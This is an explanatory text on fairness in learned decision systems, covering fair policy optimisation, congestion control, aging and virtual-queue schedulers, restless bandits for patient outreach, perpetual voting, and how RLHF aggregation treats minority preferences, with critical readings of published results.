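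### When everyone is alike

Return weighting is unnecessary if the participants are interchangeable. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) proves this for many identical participants who share limited resources, such as taxis competing for passengers. If the roles in any policy are randomly shuffled among the taxis, the expected total return stays the same, but each taxi's expected return becomes the average. A welfare function that favours equality and treats all taxis alike therefore scores the shuffled policy at least as high as the original.

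The designer can therefore train on the plain sum, as long as the policy treats all the taxis alike. The controller needs to track only how many taxis are in each place and how many should take each action. A random draw then determines which taxis take which actions. In this special case, making expected returns fair does not reduce their sum.

Tu and colleagues tested the approach on deteriorating machines that share a limited number of replacements. They scored each policy with a weighted average of the machines' returns, giving the lowest return the most weight and each higher return half the weight of the one before it. With five machines and one set of costs, the best possible score was 13.77.

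| Method | Fairness-weighted score |
|---|---|
| New method, trained for several group sizes at once | 13.28 |
| Ordinary learned controller trained on the sum | 12.83 |
| Whittle index | 12.47 |
| Replacing every machine in turn | 11.87 |

The strict rotation gave every machine the same number of replacements, but it did worst of these four because it did not account for which machines needed them.

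In a second test, the researchers built a taxi simulator from New York trip records. They ran a policy trained on a summed objective twice, once assigning jobs to taxis at random and once always choosing the lowest-numbered taxis. Average income was similar in both runs, but the fairness-weighted score was clearly lower under the fixed order. With 60 taxis and random assignment, that score was 44.2, close to the average income of 45.9. Since the policy was the same in both runs, the difference in fairness came from how jobs were assigned.

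The proof assumes that participants are interchangeable, so it doesn't cover the minorities that a plain sum is most likely to starve. If one site yields a tenth as much as another, swapping the two would change the total. Tu and colleagues leave populations with different types of participant to future work.

### Sharing an Internet link

Learned congestion control returns to the problem that alpha-fairness originally addressed. Aurora, a controller introduced in 2019, learns how fast one sender should transmit. Its reward is

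10 × throughput − 1,000 × delay − 2,000 × loss

This objective counts only Aurora's own connection, so any unfairness comes from leaving out the other connections, not from adding them up. Aurora uses a link well when no other connection shares it. In *Fair-Aurora*, Mbrice and Liu (2026) retrained Aurora in a simple simulator, where it used 93.8 percent of a changing link's capacity. CUBIC, a widely used hand-written method, used 65.5 percent.

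They then tried three ways of making it share, changing one part of the training at a time:

- a penalty whenever the connection exceeds its estimated fair share, with a weight λ;
- two extra observations, namely an estimate of how many connections are competing and the connection's own share of the capacity;
- a larger penalty for lost data, which should make the controller back off sooner.

In the main test, one modified connection competed with one ordinary Aurora connection over 50 runs. One connection had the link to itself for the first 50 steps, so the other had to take capacity already in use. A separate test replaced the ordinary Aurora connection with CUBIC. The results below use the best setting of each penalty and give throughput in megabits per second.

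| Controller | Jain's index against Aurora | Its throughput and Aurora's | Its throughput and CUBIC's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Aurora | 0.901 | not listed | 3.03 and 0.32 |
| Fair-share penalty (λ = 2) | 0.876 | 2.3 and 1.3 | 3.24 and 0.25 |
| Extra observations | 0.863 | 2.3 and 1.2 | 3.17 and 0.28 |
| Larger loss penalty (8,000) | 0.873 | 1.3 and 2.2 | 2.35 and 0.45 |

Mbrice and Liu emphasise that the controller with extra observations scored 0.863 with no fairness term in its reward, and they conclude that missing information is an important cause of unfairness. But two ordinary Aurora connections scored 0.901, higher than any of the modified versions, and the controller that could see its own share still took nearly twice as much as its rival. The differences between the scores are also small compared with the variation between runs, and each version was trained only once. The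 experiment therefore gives no evidence that any of the three changes made two Aurora connections share more fairly.

The ordinary version may have scored well because of its training conditions. Mbrice and Liu trained it on links that randomly lost up to 5 percent of the data. They think this taught it to slow down quickly at any sign of congestion, so when two such controllers share a link, both slow down.

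Raising the fairness penalty to λ = 5 made the result much worse. Jain's index fell to 0.638, and the modified connection got 3.1 megabits while the competing connection got 0.4. Mbrice and Liu suggest that the controller learned to speed up while it was alone, when the penalty didn't apply, and then kept its advantage.

CUBIC fared far worse against Aurora than a second Aurora connection did. Ordinary Aurora took more than nine times as much throughput as CUBIC, and the fair-share penalty and the extra observations widened the gap. Only the larger loss penalty narrowed it, raising CUBIC's throughput by 0.13 megabits and lowering Aurora's by 0.68. Combined throughput fell by about 16 percent, but it barely changed in the tests between Aurora connections.

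The extra observations looked more useful when connections came and went. In a single simulated sequence with up to four connections, they gave an index of 0.92 to 0.95 when at least three were active, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for ordinary Aurora. With only two connections, ordinary Aurora again had a slightly higher index, 0.99 versus 0.97.

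## Aging and guaranteed minimum service

Fair training objectives correct long-run averages, which change slowly when someone's service stops. Operating systems have long had methods that respond directly to waiting. A scheduler can raise a request's priority as it waits (aging) or track how much service each user is still due. Both can run on top of a learned controller without a new training algorithm.

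### Raising priority with time

Strict priority can starve a routine request, and shortest-job-first can starve a long one, if the requests that go first never stop arriving. Shortest-job-first is still attractive because it greatly reduces the average delay. *Efficient LLM Scheduling by Learning to Rank* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three requests need 10, 2 and 1 seconds. Served in that order, they finish after 10, 12 and 13 seconds, an average of 11.7. Served shortest first, they finish after 1, 3 and 13 seconds, an average of 5.7. The long request finishes three seconds later, and every short request that arrives before the long one starts will delay it further.

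Aging adds a term that grows with the wait:

priority = base + c × waiting time

Suppose urgent requests have a base of 10, routine ones have a base of 1, and c is 0.5 per minute. After 18 minutes a routine request reaches 1 + 0.5 × 18 = 10, and from then on it outranks every new arrival. Urgent requests that arrived during those 18 minutes stay ahead of it, because they age at the same rate. The rule is therefore first come, first served, with an 18-minute head start for urgent requests.

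A finite wait also requires that only a limited number of requests can get ahead, that each finishes or gives up its turn within a limited time, and that the processor keeps working. Suppose ten requests are waiting when a routine one arrives, at most five more arrive each minute, and each takes at most 15 seconds. If only those ten and the requests that arrive in the next 18 minutes can go first, no more than 10 + 5 × 18 = 100 requests get ahead, and the routine request starts within 25 minutes.

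When a learned controller sets the base priority, that priority must also be bounded. If the controller can give new arrivals ever higher scores, no fixed rate of aging guarantees that those already waiting will catch up.

Suppose the processor in the same example is overloaded, with five requests arriving each minute and only four finished, so the backlog grows by one a minute. After eight hours, 480 requests are waiting, which is two hours of work. Aging still gets every request served eventually, so nobody starves, but later arrivals wait longer and longer, and no time limit holds for all of them. Bounded waiting would require more capacity or a rule for turning requests away.

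A designer can also build aging into the reward. In the 1990s Robert Crites and Andrew Barto used reinforcement learning to control four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, and penalised the squares of passengers' waiting times. Squaring makes the penalty for a 60-second wait equal to that for 36 ten-second waits, instead of six. The penalty for each additional second grows in proportion to the time already spent waiting. At the traffic light, one more second would therefore add about 300 times as much penalty for a driver in the fifth minute at red as for one who pulled up a second ago. The trained elevator controllers outperformed the hand-written ones in the comparison. The squared penalty discourages long waits but does not set a maximum.

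### Schedulers for language model requests

Companies that run language models constantly face the long-job problem. A request's running time depends heavily on the length of the answer, which the scheduler doesn't know in advance. Fu and colleagues trained a small model to rank prompts by the expected length of their answers, because shortest-job-first scheduling needs only the order of the lengths. Average latency was up to 6.9 times lower than under first come, first served, and the ranking model added less than 2 percent to the processing time.

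To protect long requests, their scheduler counts how many steps in a row it has passed over each one. When the count reaches a threshold, the request moves ahead of the others for a fixed number of steps and then returns to its old rank. The researchers measured the longest pause each user experienced, either before the answer began or between two pieces of it. The protection reduced the average longest pause by a factor of up to 3.4. It raised latency by less than 10 percent in most tests and less than 30 percent in all of them. An average can still hide a few very long pauses, so this result doesn't show how long the worst pause could be.

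Later schedulers use similar protections:

- *Ranking Before Serving* (2025) raises a request's priority after two minutes.
- *Chimera* (2026) counts missed turns and promotes a request temporarily, much as Fu and colleagues do.
- *Clairvoyant* (2026) moves a request to the front once it has waited three times as long as short requests do on average.
- *Fairness-Aware and Latency-Controllable Scheduling for Chunked-Prefill LLM Serving* (2026) weighs waiting time against the amount of the prompt still to process, so the ratio of the two weights does the work of c.

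Promoting requests after a fixed wait can cancel the benefit of short-first scheduling during congestion. If the limit is two minutes and every request waits longer than that, every request is promoted, and promotion no longer distinguishes between them. Promoting a long request also delays other requests more when the system can't interrupt it. *Clairvoyant* assumes that it can't, because stopping would throw away the partly finished computation.

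*Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) limits how often promotions happen. A request that the predictor labels long becomes eligible once it has waited longer than 80 percent of past requests did. After every five short requests, one promotion becomes due and stays due until the scheduler admits the oldest eligible long request. A request with three older eligible requests ahead of it therefore waits for at most about twenty short ones. This guarantee sets no fixed time limit under overload, because the number of older requests keeps growing.

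The researchers tested the rule in a simulator using 100 stretches of real request traffic from Microsoft Azure, with the arrival rate and request lengths rescaled. The table gives waits in seconds. The last two columns show the wait that only 1 percent of requests exceeded, for short and long requests separately.

| Rule | Average wait | Slowest 1% of short requests | Slowest 1% of long requests |
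|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0.179 | 0.771 | 0.766 |
| Short first | 0.123 | 0.285 | 2.097 |
| Short first with unlimited aging | 0.178 | 0.970 | 0.491 |
| Short first with limited promotions | 0.146 | 0.565 | 1.446 |

Short-first scheduling cut the average wait by 31 percent but nearly tripled the longest waits of long requests. Unlimited aging reversed that harm, but it also lost almost all of the gain in average wait and left short requests worse off than under first come, first served. Limiting promotions kept more than half of the gain, but the longest waits of long requests were still almost twice as long as under first come, first served.

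Prediction errors can move the harm to other people. In simulations with artificial traffic, short-first scheduling gave short requests a 99th-percentile wait of 1.24 seconds when every label was correct. When the predictor labelled 5 percent of short requests as long, that wait rose to 7.03 seconds. Zhang and colleagues point out that the average wait over all requests can hide this increase.

### Keeping count of service owed

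Aging resets a site's waiting bonus after each turn. Suppose the controller gives each round to one of the two sites from earlier, with yields of 10 and 1, and adds 0.1 to the second site's score for every round it waits. The second site gets a turn after about 90 rounds, its score drops back to 1, and it waits about 90 rounds again. It doesn't starve, but it gets only about 1 percent of the rounds.

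A *virtual queue* aims at a chosen share instead. The designer sets a minimum share m, and after each round the controller updates the count of service owed:

Q becomes max(Q + m − s, 0)

Here s is 1 if the site got the round and 0 if it didn't. The controller then serves the site with the largest

V × yield + Q

where V is a setting that determines how much yield counts against the debt.

Suppose the second site has a minimum share of 0.1 and the first site has none. At V = 1, the first site scores 10 and the second scores 1 + Q, where Q is the second site's service debt. Q grows by 0.1 a round, so the second site waits about 90 rounds for its first turn, the same as with aging. But that turn reduces Q by only 1, from about 9 to about 8, and Q recovers in nine or ten rounds, so the second site gets one round in ten from then on.

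At V = 0.1 the scores are 1 and 0.1 + Q, so the first turn comes after about 9 rounds. The long-run share is again one in ten. At either setting, average output falls 9 percent, from 10 units a round to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1.

The controller never makes up the initial delay. After 1,000 rounds at V = 1, the second site has had about 91 turns instead of 100. The shortfall stays near nine turns, so its share of all rounds approaches zero, but this doesn't help a patient who needed one of the first 90 visits.

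A virtual queue responds to recent neglect much faster than weighting by past returns does. Over 100 rounds without service, the second site's debt rises by 10, which more than outweighs the difference in yield at V = 1.

A low V looks better in this example because the yields never change. Suppose instead that the second site yields 8 units on every fifth day, when it holds a market, and 1 unit on other days, and that ties go to the first site. At V = 0.1 the second site gets every market day, which is twice its minimum, and average output is 9.6. At V = 1 more debt must build up before the second site gets a turn, so it waits until day 25 and then gets every second market day. That meets the minimum exactly and raises average output to 9.8. A larger V lets the controller wait for days with better yields, but it also delays the site's first turn.

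*Achieving Utility-Delay-Reliability Tradeoff in Stochastic Network Optimization with Finite Buffers* (2015) states the general form of this trade-off for communication networks. As V increases, the gap between the achieved cost and the lowest possible cost shrinks at least as fast as 1/V, while the average backlog grows in proportion to V.

The method also works when the controller has to learn the yields. Li, Liu and Ji (2019), in *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, combine virtual queues with optimistic estimates of each option's yield, which encourage the controller to try options it knows little about. They prove that the long-run shares meet any set of minimums that leaves some slack. They then simulated three options, some of them unavailable in some rounds, with up to two chosen at a time. A learner with no minimums chose the least productive option in 40 percent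 of rounds, against a target of 50 percent. With virtual queues it reached the target at every setting tested, though at the highest setting of V this took more than 10,000 rounds. The experiment tests the correction of a low share rather than of starvation, because no option starved even without the guarantee.

If the minimums add up to more than the capacity, no setting of V can meet them all. Two sites that are each promised 60 percent of the rounds together accumulate at least 0.2 turns of new debt every round. The operator can at least see from the growing debt that the minimums are too high.

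### The debt as a price

The virtual queue also solves a standard problem in constrained optimisation. Suppose a designer wants to maximise total output while giving the second site at least a tenth of the rounds. The usual method adds a bonus, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, to the controller's reward for each round at the second site. A round is then worth 10 at the first site and 1 + λ at the second. The first site gets every round if λ is below 9, and the second gets every round if λ is above 9. A mixture is optimal only when λ is exactly 9.

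The virtual queue's updates produce this number automatically. Q settles near 9 when V is 1 and near 0.9 when V is 0.1, so Q/V is about 9 in both cases. *Delay Reduction via Lagrange Multipliers in Stochastic Network Optimization* (2009) proves a version of this for a single queue in randomly changing conditions, where the backlog tends to move towards a value set by the multiplier. At this multiplier, raising the guaranteed minimum by one percentage point lowers the aggregate objective by 0.09 units a round.

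Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extend the idea to reinforcement learning, where today's action changes tomorrow's state. For each action in each state, their algorithm learns one estimate of future reward and another of future progress towards the minimum. It picks the action with the highest value of

reward estimate + (Z/η) × progress estimate

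where Z is the virtual queue and η is a constant. Z changes only once in a long batch of episodes, because the two estimates need time to catch up with each new price. The algorithm also aims slightly above the required minimum, to allow for errors.

Wei and colleagues prove that the expected total shortfall is zero after enough episodes. With ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a spare margin of 1 unit in the constraint, their condition requires about 2 × 10²⁴ episodes, before including a logarithmic factor that raises the number further. The guarantee also applies only to the sum over all episodes, so generous service late in training can cancel out neglect at the start. An organisation that trains on live patients would need a separate limit on each patient's wait.

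### Minimum service for restless bandits

Patients who never get a call under the Whittle index are an obvious case for a guaranteed minimum, but the Whittle method is fast only because it calculates each patient's index from that patient's data alone. Herlihy and colleagues tried to guarantee every patient one call per fixed period within this method, and concluded that the indices could then no longer be calculated separately. The boost needed to move a due patient into the group that gets calls depends on everyone else's index, and if every patient can get such a boost, the index no longer distinguishes between them. If 50 patients fall due on the same day and staff can make only 20 calls, 30 patients miss the deadline. Some calls should therefore have been made earlier, and choosing which ones requires considering all the patients together.

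Herlihy and colleagues therefore guarantee each patient a minimum probability of a call every day. Their method gives each patient a fixed daily probability, chosen to maximise the total time that patients spend taking their treatment. A random draw picks exactly as many patients as the staff can call. The researchers compared this method with a simpler one, proposed by Prins and colleagues, in a simulation of 100 patients over 180 days with 20 calls a day. The simpler method divides the days into blocks, reserves enough calls in each block to reach everybody once, and uses the Whittle index to assign the remaining calls. In the table, 100 percent is the benefit of the Whittle index and 0 percent is the result of making no calls.

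| Rule | Minimum calls per patient | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Whittle index | None | 100% |
| Minimum daily chance of 5.6% | 10 on average | 88.7% |
| One call in every 18-day block | 10 | 90.8% |
| Minimum daily chance of 10% | 18 on average | 80.8% |
| One call in every 10-day block | 18 | 81.5% |
| Strict rotation | 36 | 57.0% |

The block figures come from the version that scattered the reserved calls randomly through each block. The versions that put them all at the beginning or end of the block kept 1 to 5 percentage points less than the minimum-chance method.

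A minimum chance prevents permanent exclusion but doesn't bound the wait. A patient with a 5.6 percent chance each day has about a 36 percent chance of getting no call in a given 18 days. The block rule does bound the wait, but at 34 days rather than 18, because a patient can be called on the first day of one block and the last day of the next. In these simulations, the block rule gave a firmer guarantee and, at its best, reduced aggregate efficiency slightly less. However, nobody has proved that it comes close to the best schedule under the same guarantee.

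Li and Varakantham avoid the gap between blocks by requiring a minimum number of calls in every period of a given length, wherever it starts. Their algorithm follows the Whittle index until someone is about to miss the minimum, then replaces the lowest-ranked person chosen with that person. They prove that waiting until the last moment is optimal under conditions that require the benefit of a call to grow as the person waits. The proof therefore doesn't cover people whose state deteriorates until a call does little, although Li and Varakantham partly blame such deterioration for the starvation they want to prevent.

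In simulations with 100 people and ten calls a round, the proposed method did better than the simple alternatives when everyone was guaranteed two calls in any 30 or 50 rounds. Results were much worse with a 15-round window, but no schedule could have met that guarantee, because it required 200 calls and 15 rounds provide only 150. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about how much a strict guarantee that staff can meet would reduce performance.

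Choosing the minimum is difficult, and Li and Varakantham do without one in a second paper. They choose people at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the benefit of a call, at a rate set by a parameter c. If a call is worth 0.8 for one patient and 0.1 for another, the first is about four times as likely to be chosen at c = 2 and about 1,100 times as likely at c = 10. Everybody has some chance of being chosen, but at high values of c that chance may be too small to matter.

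Most of these calculations assume that the controller knows how people respond to calls. In *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints*, Wang, Xiong and Li (2023) drop that assumption and guarantee each person a minimum long-run share of calls. They prove that, with high probability, the total loss of reward and the total shortfall in service both grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore approaches zero, but people may receive less than their minimum share while the controller is learning.

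*Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) objects that a fixed minimum per period ignores differences between people. The objection is reasonable in a programme where most patients take their tablets without any calls, because a guaranteed call to one of them uses up a call that somebody else may need. A designer could set different minimums for different patients, but would then depend on the same predictions of benefit that caused the exclusion.

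### Voters who keep losing

A group that decides many questions by majority can outvote the same minority every time. In 2020 the computer scientist Martin Lackner proposed *perpetual voting*, a close counterpart to aging in which the weight of a vote depends on how earlier decisions went for that voter.

Suppose the clinic's 95 morning patients and five shift workers vote each week on the time of the session. Each person's vote starts with a weight of 1, which rises by 1 after each loss and returns to 1 after a win. The morning patients win the first 19 votes with a combined weight of 95. By then each shift worker has a weight of 20, so the five together have 100 and win the twentieth vote. Their weights then return to 1, and the cycle repeats.

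The shift workers get one session in twenty, which matches their share of the voters and is also the proportionally fair schedule. The rule produces this schedule without any measure of benefit, so it does not account for the shift workers' larger gain from each session.

Lackner calls a run of lost decisions a dry spell, and one test of a voting rule is whether it limits how long a dry spell can last. In the clinic the limit is 19 weeks, but only if the five shift workers want the same thing. If one of them votes alone against the other 99 people, that person loses 99 times before winning.

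The rule also rewards insincere voting. A patient who prefers the morning session and expects it to win anyway can vote for a midnight session, which nobody wants, and still attend in the morning. Losing that vote increases the patient's weight in a later decision where the result is less certain.

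## Minority preferences in language model training

Companies that train language models also have to combine the choices of people who disagree. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. A single *reward model* learns to score answers, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people choose.
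3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.
4. During this training, a penalty holds the language model near its starting point.

Preferences are combined in the second step, although nobody has to choose a welfare function. Standard training ignores who made each choice and fits one formula to all of them:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

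Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the best fit for a single reward model is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. If 60 percent of people choose A and 40 percent choose B, the Bradley-Terry formula matches the data when A scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41, more than B. The gap would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose A six times in ten.

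### From 60–40 to 98–2

The penalty in the fourth step is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting values. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(score / β)

If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and β is 0.1, A becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as B, so the trained model gives A about 98 percent of the time. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The table shows how often the model gives A.

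| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

These figures are for the optimum, which training that stops early would not reach. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that needs no separate reward model, has the same optimum.

The starting model also affects the result. If it gives B 90 percent of the time, training at β = 0.1 raises A to only 87 percent. If it never gives B, the trained model won't either, whatever score B gets, because the formula multiplies the score's effect by zero. A minority can therefore lose its preferred answer before anyone collects choices. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this extreme case preference collapse and shows that replacing the KL divergence with related measures doesn't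 prevent it.

Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that favours answers the starting model would give. If variety has a weight of 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, the trained model gives A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. This is also the proportionally fair split, for the same reason that the shift workers' share of clinic sessions matched their share of the patients. But a randomly chosen user gets their preferred answer only 52 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if the model always gives A.

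In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the best results came from weights between the standard setting and full proportionality. They suggest noise is one reason. In their dataset, raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and other researchers attribute much of that to random error. Amplifying the majority helps cancel such errors, but a single choice from each person isn't enough to tell whether a dissenting rater made a mistake or wanted something different.

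### Whose choices move the result

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that pooled training gives each participant the same average welfare as a lottery would. The lottery answers each question by picking one of the people who labelled it and following that person's choice. In that lottery, a group that supplies 5 percent of the labels decides about 5 percent of the answers, so whoever recruits the labellers sets the groups' weights. The proof assumes that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of measured features of the answer, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the labellers saw.

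The lottery describes a model that chooses options with the reward model's probabilities, as happens when β = 1 and the starting model gives every option the same probability, so it does not contradict the 98 percent figure. If the 95 morning patients and five shift workers labelled the clinic's options, this model would choose an evening session about one week in twenty. At β = 0.1, the trained model would choose one about once in six trillion weeks.

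When people choose consistently, the lottery also does not account for how much each of them has at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the lottery's loss of total welfare can be arbitrarily large, because a small group may care intensely about something that the majority only slightly opposes. With pooled choices, a shift worker who gained 1,000 units from an evening session would still have only one vote.

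The researchers also estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model answers. Some of them fared worse under pooled training than if the model had picked between answers at random. Some also fared worse than random under a policy that maximised total welfare using everyone's estimated preferences, so better information about how strongly people hold their preferences would not by itself protect everyone.

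### Experiments with conflicting groups

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested the reward model separately from the rest of the training. The researchers simulated three groups of 20 raters. One group preferred short answers, one detailed answers and one technical answers. Each rater chose according to their group's preference 80 to 85 percent of the time, and the raters made 971 comparisons in total across 20 prompts. The researchers then compared one pooled reward model with three models, each trained on a cluster of similar choices. The table shows how often each approach predicted the choices of raters held back for testing.

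| Group, as the paper labels it | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First minority | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second minority | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The pooled model did worse than chance (50%) for two groups and overall. Separate models reduced the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But the three groups had equal numbers of raters, despite the labels. The experiment therefore shows that averaging can fail some groups even when no group is a majority, but it doesn't test the effect of being outnumbered. Gopinadh and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled data and fixed number of clusters limit how far the result generalises. They also did not use the reward model to train a language model.

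Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with conflicting preferences and varied the groups' sizes. They measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

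Most of the damage came at a ratio of two to one, where the reward model already predicted the minority's preferences slightly less accurately than chance. Training a language model on it would tend to push answers away from what the minority wanted.

### Distortion

Pooled choices can also fail by the standard of the summed objective itself. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this failure as *distortion*:

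distortion = highest achievable average benefit / average benefit achieved

Distortion measures a method's worst case over all possible populations, where each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1. A distortion of 1 means the method loses none of the achievable benefit, and a distortion of 2 means it can lose half.

The size of the problem depends on how consistently people choose the answer that benefits them more. Gölz and colleagues describe this with a number that they call β, which has nothing to do with the penalty strength, so it appears here as s. A person who gains 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 73 percent of the time at s = 1 and 99.3 percent at s = 5. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

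(s / 2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

This is about 1.08 at s = 1, 2.5 at s = 5 and 5 at s = 10. More consistent choices make the worst case worse because they give less information about how strongly people feel.

The proof uses a small minority with a strong need. Suppose s is 5, and 20 percent of people gain 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The other 80 percent gain nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the other answers. When A is compared with any other answer, the minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority chooses A 38 percent of the time because its preference is weak. Overall, A wins half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. The data therefore don't favor A, even though its average benefit is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

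RLHF's distortion can be far above this minimum. Without a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, the distortion is at least about s when s is large, which is twice the minimum. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially with s. In the example that proves this, most people like answer C best and get a little from A, while a tiny minority likes only B. Raters mostly compare A or B with C, and B wins slightly more of these comparisons than A because of its few devoted supporters. If the starting model almost never writes C, training can effectively favor only A or B, and it favors B. This harms the majority, since nearly everyone gets nothing from B.

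Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum distortion. It looks for a policy that no permitted alternative would beat in more than half of comparisons. But low distortion doesn't protect a minority. If 60 percent prefer A, 40 percent prefer B and every policy is permitted, the resulting policy always gives A.

### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF was an early attempt to apply max-min fairness to this problem. Chakraborty and colleagues start from an impossibility result, which has three steps:

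1. The pooled reward model learns the weighted average of the groups' preferences.
2. If a group has share η of the data and its preferences differ from the others' by ε, the mismatch between its own reward and the pooled one is at least proportional to ε × (1 − η).
3. A policy trained on the pooled reward therefore falls short of the group's own best policy by an amount that also has a minimum proportional to ε × (1 − η).

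With two groups, the minimum mismatch for a 20 percent minority is four times that for the 80 percent majority. The theorem shows that one reward cannot perfectly suit groups with conflicting preferences, but not that the minority must get nothing. Any single policy, including a max-min one, faces the same conflict.

The remedy first sorts people into groups. The algorithm starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats. In tests, every simulated rater was in the right group after four rounds. The language model is then trained in steps, each time on the reward of the group that currently has the lowest average score.

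The researchers trained Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on three pairs of conflicting preferences. They measured how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers to 50 prompts better than the original model's. The table shows this win rate for the preference that was in the minority when the data were unbalanced.

| Pair of tastes | One reward, outnumbered 10 to 1 | One reward, equal groups | Max-min |
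|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Second | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Third | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Max-min training raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the unbalanced single reward, without lowering the majority's. But the max-min models appear to have learned from equal numbers of each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. The gain over that column is 8 points for the first pair and 2 to 3 for the others. There were 50 prompts, so each one accounts for 2 points.

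The method also needs scores that are comparable between groups. People's choices determine only the differences between scores, so one group's reward model would still predict the same choices if we added 5 to all its scores. But that group would then rarely have the lowest score, and the algorithm would stop protecting it.

### Four aggregation rules compared

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared several ways of combining group rewards in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. In their *federated* training, each group keeps its data private and sends only scores to a central server. They treated each country in the Pew Research Center's global attitudes surveys as one group and trained Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, to rank the answers to survey questions as people in each country would.

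The server combined the countries' scores by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by using a new rule called adaptive alpha. This rule gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far, and switches to plain averaging when the scores are similar. It is not alpha-fairness, despite its name.

In one set of runs, the reward was the correlation between the model's ranking and each country's. The model's ranking exactly matched that of the worst-served country 31 percent of the time under adaptive alpha and 28 percent of the time under the minimum rule, even though the minimum rule's purpose is to protect the worst-served country.

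Another measure, scored from 0 to 1, gives credit for each option in the right position. The table shows the worst-served country's score for models trained on three rewards.

| Reward used in training | Adaptive alpha | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Credit for each position | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Exact match only | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

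The minimum rule scored below adaptive alpha in every row, but only by 0.01. It may score lower because it takes the minimum separately for each question. The worst-served country can change from question to question, so the rule doesn't directly raise the score of the country that does worst overall.

These figures don't support Srewa and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive alpha protects the worst-served group best. Plain averaging did better in two of the three rows, and the maximum rule matched or beat adaptive alpha in all three. Adaptive alpha's clearest advantage was in the average score across countries when training gave credit for each position, where it scored 0.61, compared with 0.58 for plain averaging and 0.53 for the minimum rule. The researchers note that the survey questions may produce relatively little conflict between groups. Each country also counted once, regardless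 of population, so none was outnumbered the way the 40 percent who prefer B are.

### Giving different people different answers

A language model can often avoid the conflict by giving each person whichever answer they prefer, A or B. If it always gives A, only 60 percent of people get the answer they prefer.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that bounds each group's distortion when people belong to several groups at once, such as parents who also work from home. The algorithm keeps separate answer probabilities for each group and serves each user a mixture of their groups' probabilities. For every group, the guaranteed distortion approaches the minimum that Gölz and colleagues proved, and it approaches 1 if the group's members share a favourite answer that the model is free to give.

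They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person for training. They calculated distortion within each of six overlapping groups, relative to the best single set of probabilities for that group, and recorded the worst result.

| Method | Worst group's distortion |
|---|---|
| Different probabilities by group | 1.08 |
| Same coffees at random for everyone | 1.12 |
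| Their algorithm without group information | 1.25 |
| Nash learning, same policy for everyone | 1.28 |

Both methods that learned one policy for everyone produced higher average welfare than random choice, but lower welfare for several groups. In a second test, which used artificial ratings of six explanations of why the sky is blue, the worst group's distortion was 1.07 with group information and 1.36 under Nash learning. Random choice did much worse, at 1.74, partly because two of the six explanations were wrong.

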